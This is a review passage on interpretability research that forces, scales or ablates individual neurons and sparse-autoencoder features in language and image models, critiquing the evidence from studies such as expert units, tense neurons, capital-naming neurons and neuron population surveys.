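The network's state also depends heavily on the last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8% to 52.2%, about the level of guessing. The sentiment neuron's activation normally rises and falls within a review, so holding it constant throughout is unusual even at a normal value.

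More recent models may represent sentiment as a direction in activation space rather than in a single neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the concept across a range of models, and that intervening on it affects their behaviour.

### Changing the tense of a translation

Translation lets researchers measure a neuron's effect more precisely, because a verb in the output either has the intended tense or doesn't. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied recurrent translation models. (The first author is Anthony Bau, not the David Bau of *GAN Dissection*.) An encoder in these models turns each English word into 500 activations, and a decoder writes the translation from them.

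For an English–Spanish model, they looked for encoder neurons whose activation on an English word best predicted the tense, number or gender of the matching Spanish word. They let the encoder finish, forced the chosen neurons at that one word, and then ran the decoder. The forced value was

v = μ_old + β(μ_old − μ_new)

where μ_old and μ_new are the neuron's average activations for the property they wanted to change and the property they wanted instead. With the averages defined this way, β has to be negative. Suppose the averages are −0.2 for past tense and 0.3 for present. To turn past into present, β = −1 gives 0.3, a typical value for the present tense, and β = −2 gives 0.8, which overshoots.

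In translations into Spanish, forcing a single neuron turned 820 of 1,225 past-tense verbs (67%) into the present and 49% of present-tense verbs into the past. In another 42% of the attempts to turn present into past, the matching Spanish words had no tense. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues call this a partial success, which seems generous, since a garbled translation would also fall into that group. At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 points of BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

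Number and gender were harder to change. Forcing the five best neurons for each gave success rates of at most 37% and 21% respectively, and forcing more neurons did not help. One possible explanation is that the model spreads these properties over more neurons than it does tense. Gender may also be harder to change because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model has to find a synonym, whereas a verb can change tense and remain the same verb. In one example, the translation of "parties" changed from the feminine *partes* to the masculine *partidos*, which usually means political parties.

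The readout can also count a failed translation as a success. When they raised a number neuron to 0.125 on the phrase "the interested parties", the translation changed from the correct plural to a correct singular. At 0.5 it became *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. Some of their tense examples needed far more extreme values, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. A standard recurrent unit of this type outputs values between −1 and 1, so the decoder would never receive such values in ordinary operation. They also don't compare their success rates with those from equally strong pushes to randomly chosen neurons.

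### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, applied the same idea to transformers and to many more concepts. They define a concept by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar number that don't. For each unit, they rank the sentences by the unit's highest activation on each one and calculate the ranking's average precision. If two of four sentences are about birds and they rank first and third, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, so the average precision is about 0.83. It reaches 1 when every bird sentence ranks above all the others.

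The units with the highest scores are the concept's "experts". GPT2-L, a model with 774 million parameters, had 414,720 candidates. These included attention block outputs as well as MLP units, so many were not neurons in the sense used here.

To make the model write about birds, Suau and colleagues set the top expert units to their median value on bird sentences, whatever the current input. They varied how many units they forced rather than how strongly. They gave the model the opening "Once upon a time". With no units forced, it wrote about a friend who taught high school, and with 40 it wrote about treasures and a horse. With 60 it wrote about house sparrows, and with 80 about "chicken-like air wings". With 200, less than 0.05% of the candidates, it repeated the word "bird".

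The method can also separate two meanings of a word. Forcing 50 expert units for "lead" in the sense of being ahead in a race produced a sentence about someone starting at the front. Forcing 100 expert units for the metal produced one about nickel, zinc and copper. The units therefore seem to respond to a word's meaning and not just its spelling. But each result is a single sentence drawn at random from the model's predictions, and another draw with the same number of units forced might have given a different result.

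Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff followed up with *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021). For 1,037 sentence openings that mention an occupation, they compared GPT2-M's probability of continuing with "she" or "her" to its probability of continuing with "he" or "his". They then forced more and more experts for "woman" or "man", this time to their mean value, until the two probabilities were equal. This worked for every opening and took a median of 15 units. Openings where the model had a stronger initial preference needed a stronger intervention.

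Average precision measures how well a unit detects a concept in the input, not how much it contributes to the output. Suau and colleagues argue that detecting a concept and producing it are closely linked in a language model, because each word the model generates becomes part of its next input, and text about football makes more words about football likely. This is plausible, but detection is an indirect way to find units that produce a concept. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, warn that a highly active neuron may respond to several things, suppress the answer, or write information that later attention heads do not use.

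Experts for different concepts also overlap. In another model, RoBERTa-L, Suau and colleagues (2020) compared the top 1% of units for "chair" with the top 1% for "table". Of all the units in either group, 46% were in both. Forcing a large set of chair experts may therefore also make the model mention tables more often, and a reader who checks the text only for chairs would not notice.

### The "say a capital" neuron

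To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a language model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions of this form to study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does this.

They chose neurons with RelP, a variant of the usual product of activation and slope. The readout was the sum of the model's five highest logits. RelP calculates the slopes in a simplified copy of the model, in which the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of the SiLU function are fixed at their values for the current input. It also halves the slope wherever a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, because otherwise it would count the neuron's contribution twice. For example, if the two numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its slope gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. Halving the slopes brings the total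 back to 6.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold for importance. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected. Scaling the activations changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups.

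The "state" group was the exception. Its six neurons have descriptions related to states and high RelP attribution scores, but steering them did not change the top prediction. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the prediction may not depend on it because "capital" and "Dallas" already point strongly to Austin. Steering may also have lowered the probability of "Austin" without making another token the most likely. In this case, the descriptions and attribution scores were not enough to predict the effect of steering.

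The single-neuron experiment used the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079− (the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23). Its description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, on all 50 questions. They measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question (for example, Austin, Texas and Dallas). On most questions, steering this neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

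The change presumably happens as the factor falls towards 0, since doubling the activation of a neuron that promotes capitals should make them more likely. If so, this is an ablation result. It shows that the model needs the neuron to answer these questions with a capital, but not that the neuron can make the model name a capital when it otherwise wouldn't.

Scaling could not have shown that, because multiplying a silent neuron's activation of 0 leaves it at 0. RelP also cannot select a silent neuron, since an activation of 0 gives an attribution of 0 whatever the slope. Suppose L23/N8079 has an activation of −4 on the Dallas question and 0 after "Dallas is a city in the state of". Forcing the neuron to −4 on the second prompt would test whether that activation is sufficient to make "Austin" overtake "Texas".

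Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model maps states to their capitals in its hidden layers. The neuron is clearly involved in answering with a capital, but it may promote all fifty capitals equally, like the imaginary neuron in the earlier example. Copying its activation from a question about Chicago into the one about Dallas would help test this. If the model still answers "Austin", the neuron probably carries the type of answer, and other neurons supply the name.

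### A model built to have clearer neurons

Researchers can design a network that is more likely to develop neurons with a clear function, instead of searching for them. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that, in every layer except the last two, keep only the 64 largest values in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The hidden state has 1,024 or 2,048 entries, so at most about 6% or 3% of them are active at any token. At the start of training, these layers gradually change from ordinary to sparse.

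The neurons in these models are entries of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, not entries inside an MLP block. Takahashi and colleagues found one that responds to words about work and occupies the same position in every layer. When they amplified it, the model wrote about work.

This result is easier to interpret than a similar one in an ordinary transformer, where almost every entry of the residual stream is nonzero at every token and a single entry usually has no clear meaning. But because the layer keeps only the 64 largest values, raising a neuron before this selection may displace the neuron that would have been 64th. Some of the measured effect could then come from losing that other neuron.

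Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that the design materially reduces performance, although they conclude that it does not. In the largest pair of models, perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. The work neuron shows that single-neuron control is possible in a network designed for it, but provides little evidence about how often it would succeed in a standard model.

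### Forcing neurons to their 1st and 99th percentiles

Choosing the forced value from each neuron's own activations avoids values like −50. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used this method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to study the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The model read 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and had to name the trait each one describes, such as Extraversion. The experiment therefore measures how the model classifies statements about personality, not whether the model itself becomes more extraverted.

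They ranked MLP neurons by average precision, as Suau and colleagues had done, and took the top 30% for each trait. To move a statement from its true trait to another, they set the neurons for the new trait to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait. They set the neurons for the true trait to the 1st percentile of their values on statements about other traits. Only a dozen statements describe each trait, so the 99th percentile is close to the highest observed value.

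They ranked and replaced values from before the nonlinearity. In a gated neuron, this presumably means the input to the gate, g·x, so the sign of u·x still determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

Harada and Hamada used two readouts, a probe trained to recognise the trait from the residual stream at layer 16 and the label that the model wrote. When they forced neurons in layer 16, the probe switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and rarely to any other. Raising the activations of the new trait's neurons was often enough to cause the switch. When they only lowered those of the true trait's neurons, the probe's answers mostly scattered over the remaining traits.

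The written labels were much harder to control. Forcing neurons in layer 16 alone almost never worked, even though 30% of that layer is about 4,300 neurons. Forcing the top 30% across the whole model changed the label as intended in up to about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce, and attempts to produce Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality often produced Extraversion instead. The effects for Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness were small.

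The most useful finding is that the two readouts differed. The probe read the same layer that the researchers forced, where a probe is most likely to be misleading. If they had relied on the probe alone, they would have reported strong control over a concept that barely affected the model's answer.

Choosing the top 30% of neurons is a weak form of selection, because every ranking has a top 30%, even if most of those neurons have little to do with the trait. The researchers used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons, set the forced values and measure the result, so the effects would probably be smaller on new statements. Forcing a random 30% of neurons to equally extreme values would show how much of the effect depends on which neurons are chosen.

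### One neuron or many

One neuron can change the answer to most questions about capitals, while thousands of neurons in one layer cannot change a personality label. This may partly reflect how close in probability the alternatives were to begin with. On the Dallas question, "Texas" is an obvious runner-up to "Austin", so a modest push could reverse their order. "She" and "he" are both natural continuations after an occupation, and a few expert units were enough to make them equally likely. A bird is an improbable subject after "Once upon a time", and producing one took about 60 units. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that concepts respond weakly when their starting probability is very low. The number of neurons needed therefore doesn't measure how widely a network distributes a concept, unless the starting probabilities are similar.

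The neurons' positions also matter. L23/N8079 is in one of the last ten layers, so few later layers can compensate for the change. The tense neuron is in the top layer of its encoder, so the decoder has to use whatever value the neuron is set to. Layer 16 is in the middle of Llama-3-8B, with half the network after it.

Even simple grammatical choices can involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues also studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The parents are". When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 chosen MLP neurons with their averages, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Forcing any one of those 200 neurons might have a measurable effect, but that would not show that the neuron handles subject–verb agreement by itself.

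As with the sets of 20 units in *GAN Dissection*, it is unclear which members of a group matter. The sparrows that appeared when Suau and colleagues went from forcing 40 experts to forcing 60 might depend on all 60, or on five of the 20 they added. Forcing those 20 alone would help settle this. If they produce birds without the first 40, they are sufficient in this context. If they don't, the two sets probably interact.

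Wang and colleagues train a separate multiplier for each neuron instead of using one value or factor for the whole group. They use two models that process pictures and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. First they find the attention heads that matter most for a task, such as writing captions. Then they disrupt those heads and look for neurons whose direct contribution to the correct answer falls. Scaling these neurons by the trained multipliers improved performance on all four tasks in both models. This is a practical way to improve a model, but as with the trained edits that Wang and Veitch studied, some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the choice of neurons.

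### Neurons chosen to succeed

In all of these experiments, the researchers forced neurons that they already expected to affect the concept. This can show that such neurons exist, but not how common they are. If only one neuron in 10,000 had a clear effect on some recognisable concept, Llama 3.1 8B would still contain about 46 such neurons, enough for many convincing case studies. Estimating the proportion requires surveying neurons chosen without regard to their effects.

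The 50 questions about capitals are also a small sample, and they differ mainly in the city they mention. The description of L23/N8079 ties it to the word "is", so the neuron might matter less for a question that leads up to the answer differently, such as a request to list three state capitals. Such prompts would test whether the neuron is about capitals or about one way of asking for them.

Most of the readouts covered only the target concept and its closest alternatives, which for L23/N8079 were the capital, the state and the city. Those three probabilities would not show whether the neuron also promotes national capitals, or the names of large cities in general. The model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary on each run, so listing the tokens that change most would take almost no extra work. Repeating the experiment with other neurons in layer 23 that are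 equally active on the same questions would then show which changes are specific to this neuron. Yona and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they replaced the Obama neuron with one for a different entity, which is the main reason their result is more convincing than most of those here.

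## Surveys of whole neuron populations

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups measured large numbers of neurons without first selecting those likely to give striking results. Most ablated neurons, inspected what activates them or analysed their weights, and few forced neurons on. Their results still help show when forcing a neuron is informative, because they indicate how much of a neuron's influence occurs at high activations, how often it contributes a single concept, and how many neurons share the same function.

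### Does the influence lie at high activations?

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. At each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2%. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 nats, that rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

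This figure makes the model look somewhat sparser than it is. As inneratom-ai notes, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about ResNet-50, an image classifier. They zeroed each channel in turn and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on every image in a standard test set. For each channel, they then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated it and calculated how much of the channel's total effect came from the top-ranked images.

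| Images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters seven to eight times as much as an average image, but there are so few of these images that together they matter little.

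Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons against each other at the same token, while Oikarinen and Weng ranked images for the same neuron, so both results could be true of one network. Suppose one neuron in a layer of ten has an activation of about 5 on every input, while the other nine stay near 0.1. Zeroing the nine weak neurons would change very little. But the strong neuron's influence is spread evenly over all inputs, so the top 10% of inputs account for only about 10% of it.

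The studies also added up effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng ablated one channel at a time and counted the size of every change, whether it improved or worsened the prediction. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed thousands of weak activations together, small changes in opposite directions could cancel. Zeroing may also overstate the importance of ordinary images in ResNet-50. A channel's average activation across a picture is rarely 0, so setting it to 0 disturbs the network on almost every image. Setting it to its usual value would disturb typical images less.

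Still, the networks probably differ. The earlier finding by Tigges and colleagues, that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations, is closer to what Oikarinen and Weng measured. In ResNet-50, even the top 10% of images account for less than a third of the effect. One reason may be that Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by a channel's average activation over the whole picture, so a strong response to a small object could count as a weak activation.

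On this evidence, forcing a neuron to a high value tests most of what it does in the Qwen model but could miss a lot in an image classifier. For example, channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 has high activations on snow and skiing and lower ones on dog-like animals. Methods that describe a channel by its top images miss the dogs. Forcing might still detect them, because only an averaging step and a weighted sum lie between this block and the class scores. Raising the channel's activation changes all the class scores in fixed proportions, whatever the forced value, so a readout of every class would show whether the channel supports dog classes.

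Descriptions of neurons also seem to work best at high activations. Tigges and colleagues asked a model to predict a neuron's activations from its written description. In the high range, using the predicted values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test over all images. Always predicting the neuron's average would score 0, and a perfect prediction would score 1. Their best method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, scored 0.07. The models and scoring differ, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

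Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such texts complement forcing because they raise a neuron's activation through its inputs, so other neurons that are normally active with it are likely to be active too.

### How often does a neuron have one function?

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The classification depends partly on the threshold for weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to topics such as other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one function or two is partly a matter of taste. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged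 by their strong activations, but the samples were small.

Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated.

The share of neurons found interpretable also depends on the method. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but a figure that can move from 1.7% to 90% should not be treated as a fixed property of neural networks. Cammarata also warns against relying too much on a single score. Tools can also give misleading results. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool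 examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this by grouping a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons cause them and how later neurons use them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. A forcing experiment can't reproduce these modes by itself, because it bypasses the earlier neurons. If the neuron's effect on later neurons depends on the context, a researcher has to force it in contexts that suit each mode.

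### Reading a neuron's contribution with the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the lens measures how the final layer responds to a small change in the residual stream at an earlier layer, and averages this response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. If w is a neuron's output vector and uₜ is the vector that the model uses to calculate token t's logit, the neuron's score for that token is

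score(t) = uₜ · Jw

Projecting w straight onto the vocabulary is simpler, but the resulting score, uₜ · w, includes only the direct effect. Suppose w is orthogonal to the vector for "Paris", but later layers typically add 0.5 to the "Paris" logit for each unit of w. Then the direct score is 0 and the J-lens score is 0.5.

The J-lens gives an average slope, so it may not predict what happens after a large push or in an unusual context. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for a concept changes between passages, which is a reason for caution. The average can also be inaccurate because some positions contribute very noisy slopes, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. The lens also scores only single tokens,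 so it can miss concepts that no single token expresses.

Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows why the contribution matters, because an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. The neuron works through negative activations, so the relevant J-lens reading is that of −w. However, it arguably contributes a word rather than a concept, since the password cracker and the Gospel writer share only the name.

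A neuron can contribute two unrelated concepts at once only if w, or −w, promotes both. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less is a share of cases, so neurons with mixed output vectors could make up more than 1% of neurons if they are rarely active. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, the effects of forcing neurons may differ between layers more because of how much of the network remains after the layer than because the vectors change meaning.

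### Evidence that neurons combine several concepts

*NeuronScope* (2026) observes that many neurons activate on several distinct patterns. Its method separates these patterns and describes each one. In three open language models, these descriptions predicted activations better than a single description did. This is evidence about which inputs activate a neuron, and the "John" neuron shows that it doesn't necessarily contradict Shone and Dunlap.

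*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vectors into components called vocabulary channels, which are unrelated to the channels of an image network. ROTATE works entirely on the weights, so it needs no text.

ROTATE begins by projecting a weight vector w onto the vocabulary, which gives each token a score z. It then measures how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens, using their kurtosis:

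kurtosis = mean over tokens of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

Here μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. For 1,000 tokens, the kurtosis is 1 if half score 1 and half score −1, and about 998 if one scores 1 and the rest score 0. To check that kurtosis was a sensible signal, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

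ROTATE then looks for a vector v of the same length as w that minimises

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards concentration on a few tokens, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding a component, the method hides the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again. Avrahamy and colleagues set the number of repetitions to 50 for each weight vector, so that number does not estimate how many concepts a neuron contains.

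ROTATE was tested on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. For each component of a neuron's gate vector, a language model wrote texts that matched the component's description and texts that did not. A component passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of ROTATE's components passed, compared with at most 49% of those taken from sparse autoencoders and 25% of random ones. In the other three layers, 46% to 58% of ROTATE's components passed.

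They inserted the output vector w into the model after a prompt of repeated words, so that the model would write out what w represents. Removing a component from w lowered the frequency of that component's top tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different component raised it by 14–24% on average, with large variation. This suggests that the components can be removed separately. However, part of the result follows from the method, because removing a component v from w directly lowers the scores of the tokens used to identify v.

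Avrahamy and colleagues stress that all components of an output vector contribute whenever the neuron is active. If those components were unrelated, Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% would be hard to explain, especially since both studies include the same Llama model. But ROTATE does not measure how many components are unrelated. Some might be variants of a single idea, or too weak to affect the output. The methods also differ, because ROTATE projects the vectors directly onto the vocabulary while the J-lens includes the typical effect of later layers. A fairer comparison would rate how related ROTATE's components are for the neurons in Shone and Dunlap's sample.

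ROTATE also gives some evidence that neurons look simpler at high activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the components of a neuron's input vectors into one description and asked a language model to compare it with descriptions based on activating texts. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by how strongly they activate the neuron, ROTATE's description won 63–69% of comparisons with one existing method. On the top 100 texts from the same source, it roughly tied with a second method that combines top texts with the vocabulary scores. The extra components seem to help most with moderate activations.

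### How many neurons share the work?

To see how the number of neurons a model needs changes with its size, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. At each token, it zeroed the weakest activations to find the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same rise as in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

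| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Increase per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column is calculated from the first and last models in each family. Much of the difference between Gemma's twentyfold rise and Granite's smaller one comes from Gemma's wider range of sizes, though Gemma's count also rises faster per doubling in model size.

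These are counts of neurons needed to predict a token, not of neurons that share one function. A larger model may use more neurons because it processes more concepts at each token, because it uses more neurons for each concept, or both. The study only zeroed neurons, so a neuron counted as unnecessary might still have a large effect when forced on.

Shone and Dunlap studied individual facts, which comes closer to counting the neurons that serve the same function. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. This looks like the redundancy in the earlier OR network, so forcing a neuron on one of these paths could be enough to promote the right answer, even if ablating it changes nothing.

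Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, but they found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as learned features do. Using many neurons is therefore not necessarily a disadvantage compared with the alternatives.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how far different concepts share neurons. The model was OpenCoder-1.5B, which writes code and has 147,456 neurons, and the concepts were elements of the Python programming language. For the "for" loop, Wilam generated one set of prompts in which the word "for" starts a loop and another in which it appears in some other role, such as inside a comment. A neuron's score is roughly

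score = (mean activation in loops − mean activation in other uses) / usual spread

where the spread comes from ordinary code at similar positions. If a neuron averages 3 in loops and 1 elsewhere, and its usual spread is 1, its score is 2.

Wilam called the 5% of neurons with the largest scores for a concept its carriers. Every concept therefore has 7,373 carriers, which makes concepts easier to compare but can't show how many neurons each one needs. The carriers of "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension, Python's compact way of building a list, overlap by about a quarter, compared with 5% by chance. The loop's carriers appear in all 24 layers and tend to carry many other Python elements too. A researcher who forced one of them to activate and measured only the effect on loops would probably miss most of what it does.

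The carriers do affect the model's predictions. For 16 elements, Wilam zeroed the carriers and measured the loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token. The median increase was 0.40 nats more than with random sets of the same size. The largest effect was for "try", at 5.95 nats more. Thousands of neurons were removed together, so these results are only weak evidence about any single one.

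### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used, and whether their results would hold on others. The post suggests trying random strings of words, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, and prompts designed to break a model's safety training. These are reasonable suggestions, because the behaviour that safety researchers most want to explain may occur on unusual inputs. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text could do something else there.

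Wilam observed this problem in experiments. To estimate the noise, Wilam generated each set of prompts twice, with different names and surrounding code. Changing the proportions of features such as nesting and length moved the scores by a median of 2.34 times the score difference between the two versions. Changing the definition of a neuron's usual spread also changed which neurons counted as carriers.

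In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. An expert's neurons look unusually selective when researchers measure them on those tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. Inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Forcing a neuron in an expert that the router hasn't chosen does nothing unless the researcher also switches on the expert, because the neuron is otherwise not part of the computation.

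ROTATE finds its components without using text, so the objection affects it less. But Avrahamy and colleagues used text to describe the components and to test the input side, so those results could still change with the dataset.

### Surveys that push neurons

| What the researchers did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Inspected neurons' activations | Cammarata, *NeuronScope*, Wilam |
| Split or edited neurons' weights | Avrahamy and colleagues |
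| Switched neurons off | Tigges and colleagues, Oikarinen and Weng, inneratom-ai, Shone and Dunlap, Wilam |
| Moved neurons' outputs to other layers | Shone and Dunlap |
| Added neurons' output vectors to the residual stream | Shone and Dunlap, *Neuron Persona Library* |

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, then steered a model by adding the neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as trained steering methods, which supports the idea that these readings can help predict the effect of adding a neuron's vector. But they chose the neurons for the task, so the result doesn't show how many others would work.

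The *Neuron Persona Library* comes closest to a forcing survey of a whole population, because it contains replies to "Who are you?" for every neuron in Qwen3-8B. It uses the longest added vector that gave a coherent reply, starting at 1.25 times the length of a typical residual stream vector and dropping to 1, 0.75 and then 0.5 times that typical length if the reply was incoherent.

The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%). For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Between 3.9% and 7.7% of the neurons could produce such a reply, depending on how often pushing the same neuron up and pushing it down both had this effect. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

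That percentage does not measure the share of neurons with a recognisable concept. A neuron for plural verbs has no obvious way to show up recognisably in an answer to "Who are you?", so the survey must miss many neurons with clear functions. It may also count neurons whose normal function has nothing to do with identity, because adding a vector as long as the residual stream vector can disturb the model in many ways. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often this happens. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the labels, and no human checked them, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when rerun in three different batch layouts.

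## Forcing learned features and checking the predicted effects

A researcher who forces a neuron can push only along its fixed output vector w. Learned features offer many more directions, because a dictionary can contain far more features than a layer has neurons. A researcher can also force one feature and record how all the other active features in later layers change, instead of watching only a few tokens. However, the features come from a second network that only approximates the one being studied.

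### The edited activation

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x from feature directions, but never exactly. Let fᵢ(x) be the activation of feature i, dᵢ its direction, with length 1, b a constant vector and e(x) the reconstruction error. Then

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ + e(x)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, forced a feature to k by changing only its own term and leaving the error as it was. All the other terms stay the same, so the edited vector is

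x′ = x + (k − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

The error e(x) has to be added back to the rebuilt vector, because leaving it out would change the model's output even if no feature were forced. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the error could contain up to 35% of it.

The formula has the same form as forcing a neuron, which adds (k − a)·w, but forcing a feature can change several neurons at once. When researchers train the autoencoder on MLP activations, each entry of dᵢ corresponds to one neuron. Suppose dᵢ is 0.8 for one ReLU neuron, −0.6 for another and 0 for the rest. Raising the feature from 0 to 5 adds 4 to the first neuron's activation and subtracts 3 from the second's. If the second neuron's activation was 1, it becomes −2, which a ReLU cannot output.

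Running the encoder again on x′ would also show changes in the activations of any other features whose encoder weights overlap with dᵢ. Those changes come from the dictionary's geometry and aren't evidence about the network, so any features used to measure the effect should come from a later layer.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of their criteria for a good dictionary was that changing a feature should have effects consistent with what activates it. This is a useful check because the autoencoder's training doesn't use downstream effects.

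They had also tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

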